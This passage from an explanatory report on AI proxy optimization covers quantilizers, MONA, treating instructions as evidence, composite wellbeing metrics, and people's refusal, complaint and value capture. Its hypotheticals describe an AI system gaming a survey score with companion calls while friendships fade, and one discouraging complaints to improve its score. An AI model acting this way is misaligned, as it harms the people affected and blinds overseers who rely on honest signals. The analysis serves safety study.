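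Quantilizing limits performance. With *q* = 0.1, the chosen plan outscores about 95 percent of ordinary plans on average, but if no ordinary plan would cure a disease, the quantilizer won't cure it either. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this kind of restriction is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens the system's planning everywhere, not just where planning is dangerous. A participant in a discussion at the research organization Forethought also says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

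A more serious limit for this report is that the bound protects best against bizarre plans. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary plans for a street replace the café owner with a machine, and those plans earn the best reviews. They make up half of the top tenth, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses one of them half the time. Choosing only high-scoring plans may also discard ordinary plans that do enormous good the score misses. *when to use quantilization* concludes that when hidden effects can be enormously good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

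MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where they make a series of choices. A manager might record who complains, show staff the names, let staff decide who goes on outings, and praise staff whose residents sound cheerful. If one manager in ten takes each step, independently of the others, only 1 in 10,000 takes all four. But if each step ranks in the top tenth when the system considers it, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes all four every time and ends up punishing complaints, even though each decision is ordinary on its own.

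*MONA* (2025) proposes limiting how far ahead a system optimizes. During training, an overseer scores each step by where it seems likely to lead, and the system gets no credit for what later happens, so it gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later trick. This could stop the system from assembling the four steps on purpose, but it doesn't help if the overseer likes each one.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

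*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems to contracts, because people can't fully specify what they want in either one. A caterer's contract with a care home might require 60 meals a day without requiring that the residents be able to chew them. A sensible caterer would still make sure they can, treating the contract as evidence of what the home wants. An AI system could treat its instructions the same way.

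Suppose a town council tells a system to raise residents' survey answers. The council may care only about the answers, or it may care about residents' lives and expect the answers to reflect them. The numbers below measure how good each plan would be for the council.

| Plan | If it cares only about answers | If it cares about residents' lives |
|---|---|---|
| Coach residents to answer 10 | 10 | −20 |
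| Hire more night staff | 6 | 6 |

A system that takes the instruction literally coaches the residents. A system that gives each interpretation a 50 percent chance calculates an expected value of −5 for coaching and 6 for hiring, so it hires. It would coach them only if it were more than about 87 percent sure that the council cared about the answers alone. Asking the council would be better still. Uncertainty also gives the system some reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them. Neth cautions that this is not guaranteed, and the reason weakens as the system becomes more confident.

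This approach helps only if the system considers the right interpretation and can learn from what people say and do that it is the right one. After a month of evening calls, the residents are cheerful and the council is pleased. A system that treats those reactions as evidence will conclude that it has understood the instruction and will have less reason to ask again.

### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

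Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies for omitted goods. The first is to let the robot's goal refer to the whole state of the world, so that the robot can leave alone whatever the proxy doesn't mention. In the earlier example of a wasteful society, a robot that eliminated friendship raised true utility only to 17.3. If the robot has to leave friendship at 15 units and can divide only the 40 wasted units among the other three goods, true utility reaches about 19.8, out of a maximum of 20.

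This simple restriction is a large improvement. But the robot has to detect friendship to leave it alone. If it detects only visits and phone calls, it can keep their number constant while the friendships behind them fade. Holding things constant can itself do harm, for instance by stopping villagers from changing their own festival.

The second remedy is to let a person update the proxy in stages. At each stage, the person finds the good where an extra unit of resources would help most and the good where it would help least. The proxy covers only those two, and the robot leaves the other goods alone.

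| Stage | Goods in the proxy | Health, comfort, entertainment, friendship | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 19.4 |
| After the first proxy | Health and friendship | 25, 30, 20, 25 | 19.9 |
| After the second proxy | Comfort and entertainment | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.0 |

The robot reaches the best possible outcome without ever having a complete description of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should treat the design of an AI system's goals as an ongoing process.

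Neth objects that this remedy assumes the original problem is already solved. To choose the two goods, people have to measure every good and know how much each contributes to true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

People who see only the signs may also make things worse by updating the proxy. Suppose the council counts every evening with the voice companion as company, so it records 45 units of friendship when there are really 10. Friendship now looks like the most plentiful good and entertainment the scarcest, so the council's next proxy moves resources from friendship to entertainment. Its members have good reason to think they are correcting an imbalance.

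Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People let the system pursue the best proxy they can think of, stop it when life seems to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only have to tell whether life is improving, not measure how good it is. This seems a sensible rule for public policy, but Neth admits that harm may be delayed and that other events, such as a natural disaster, can make it hard to tell what the system caused. The rule also wouldn't prevent the failure this report describes, because people would have no reason to stop a system while life seems to be getting better.

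### Measuring more things

Governments already publish dashboards that show health, income, safety and life satisfaction side by side. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics for AI systems too, since several are harder to game at once, and not combining them into one score. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work.

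The Flourishing AI Benchmark applies this approach to language models. It scores their answers on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning, character and faith, and combines the scores with a geometric mean (the seventh root of their product), so good scores in other areas can't fully make up for a very low one. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh has an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. However, the benchmark grades only what models write, so it doesn't show whether anyone's life goes better after talking to them.

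A proposal from August 2026 tries to measure people's lives directly. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, list physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would combine surveys with other records, such as time spent with other people, sickness absence and air quality. Their "Return on Flourishing" divides the change in flourishing by the resources it took. Before an organization expands its use of an AI system, it would normally have to show that:

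1. the overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise;
2. no important dimension falls below a threshold that people agreed on in advance;
3. no group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss;
4. the result holds up under different weights, measures and time periods;
5. no feasible alternative does better.

In one hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers lose autonomy, security, contact with colleagues and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but the proposed safeguards would require the company to redesign the jobs before going further.

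The proposal would probably detect the problem with the voice companion. Ruan and colleagues point out that someone's loneliness score can stay the same while they spend less time with loved ones or have fewer people to call when they are ill. They also cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which people who used more flattering chatbots for three weeks became less satisfied with meeting others in person, a change that a survey only about the chatbot would not measure.

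The researchers emphasize that they have not tested the framework and that it isn't a ready-made goal for an AI system. But they also suggest giving AI systems goals that add a weighted flourishing score to profit or output. A large enough gain in profit could then offset a loss of flourishing, which their approval rules try to prevent.

An optimizer may sacrifice something even when it counts toward the score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the score rises with both the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction, but the best achievable score comes from preparing as many meals as possible and giving up on satisfaction completely.

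Multiplying the components may not solve this either. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) multiplies measures of agency, wellbeing and economic stability so that a society needs all three to score high. Simulated agents still found a way to score well with heavy automation and little redistribution, contrary to the measure's purpose. One simulation by an independent researcher is weak evidence about real economies, but it is a useful warning about composite scores. Kandasamy proposes enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately.

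Minimum levels limit the damage. In the model with four goods, requiring the robot to leave at least nine units for friendship avoids most of the loss. But the robot still takes everything above the minimum, so people have to set the minimum well, and they can set one only for something they have thought of.

The best argument for adding indicators is that they make faking harder. A phone companion can lower a loneliness score. If the council also counts hours spent with other people, the system needs the minibus to bring residents together, and if the council asks who would collect each resident's medicine, the passengers have to know each other fairly well. With enough indicators, the easiest way to satisfy them all may be to help residents become friends. But nobody can prove that a list has reached this point, and a more capable system will have more ways to satisfy the list without friendship.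 The theorem about omitted goods still applies as long as the list omits one good that competes for resources.

### Refusing, leaving and complaining

A fixed indicator measures only what somebody thought to measure. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, or which metrics would capture it. They recommend listening to people's own accounts and involving those whom a system affects most. For example, the old man at the café can complain that nobody rings his daughter any more, even though no survey covers it.

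People can reveal losses they can't explain by refusing or leaving an AI service. A resident may stop answering the voice companion because the calls leave her feeling flat, without knowing why. Her decision is useful information if she can stop easily and has something else to do with her evening. Residents also need the freedom to change the measure, since otherwise her complaint is just another comment on a survey that measures the wrong thing. They could decide, for example, that the council should stop counting calls as company.

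These freedoms can easily become formalities. A complaints office may have no power to change anything. A resident may be free to leave a care home but find that no other home has a bed. Companies can also make refusal tiresome. A study that Thomas and Uminsky cite found designs that obstruct or mislead users on about 11 percent of some 11,000 shopping websites. Documented consent is also weak protection when the government that wants it supplies the evidence for it, as the UNESCO nominations showed.

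Complaints are valuable to a council, but if it includes their number in the system's score, the system could improve that score by preventing complaints. The easiest way might be to make complaining difficult or frightening. It would be safer for people to read the complaints and decide what to do, without rewarding the system for having few of them. This is slow and gives up some of the convenience that made the system attractive.

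The would-be doctor shows a harder limit. She might be free to refuse, leave and complain, but she is content and doesn't want to. Meeting women who became doctors could still change her mind. Similarly, it would help if neighbouring towns didn't all use the same system, so that residents could see what life is like without it.

### When people adopt the measure as their own goal

People can also lose the ability to correct a measure because they have come to want what it measures. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values encounters a simple, usually numerical version of them, and begins to make decisions by the simple version instead. For example, a man might buy a step counter to improve his health and, a year later, walk on a sore knee to reach his daily step target.

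Neth agrees that something has gone wrong in such cases but doesn't think distortion alone explains it, since a simple measure can help people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. He argues that value capture is often bad because people who pursue a proxy for long enough sacrifice what it leaves out. Using a proxy may be fine for people who don't pursue it too hard, and the step counter probably did the man good for the first few months.

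Value capture undermines the other safeguards because they rely on people who still care about more than the score. Suppose the council publishes a weekly flourishing score, and the town becomes proud of ranking first in the region. The minibus then leads to a few quarrels, and the town drops to fourth. Residents are free to complain, but they complain about the minibus, and the council responds by bringing back the calls.

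One partial defence is to ask some people to judge the town without seeing the score. They could spend time with the residents and report what they find in their own words. If their reports conflict with the score, the council has a reason to investigate. This only helps if the council still wants to know whether the score is wrong.
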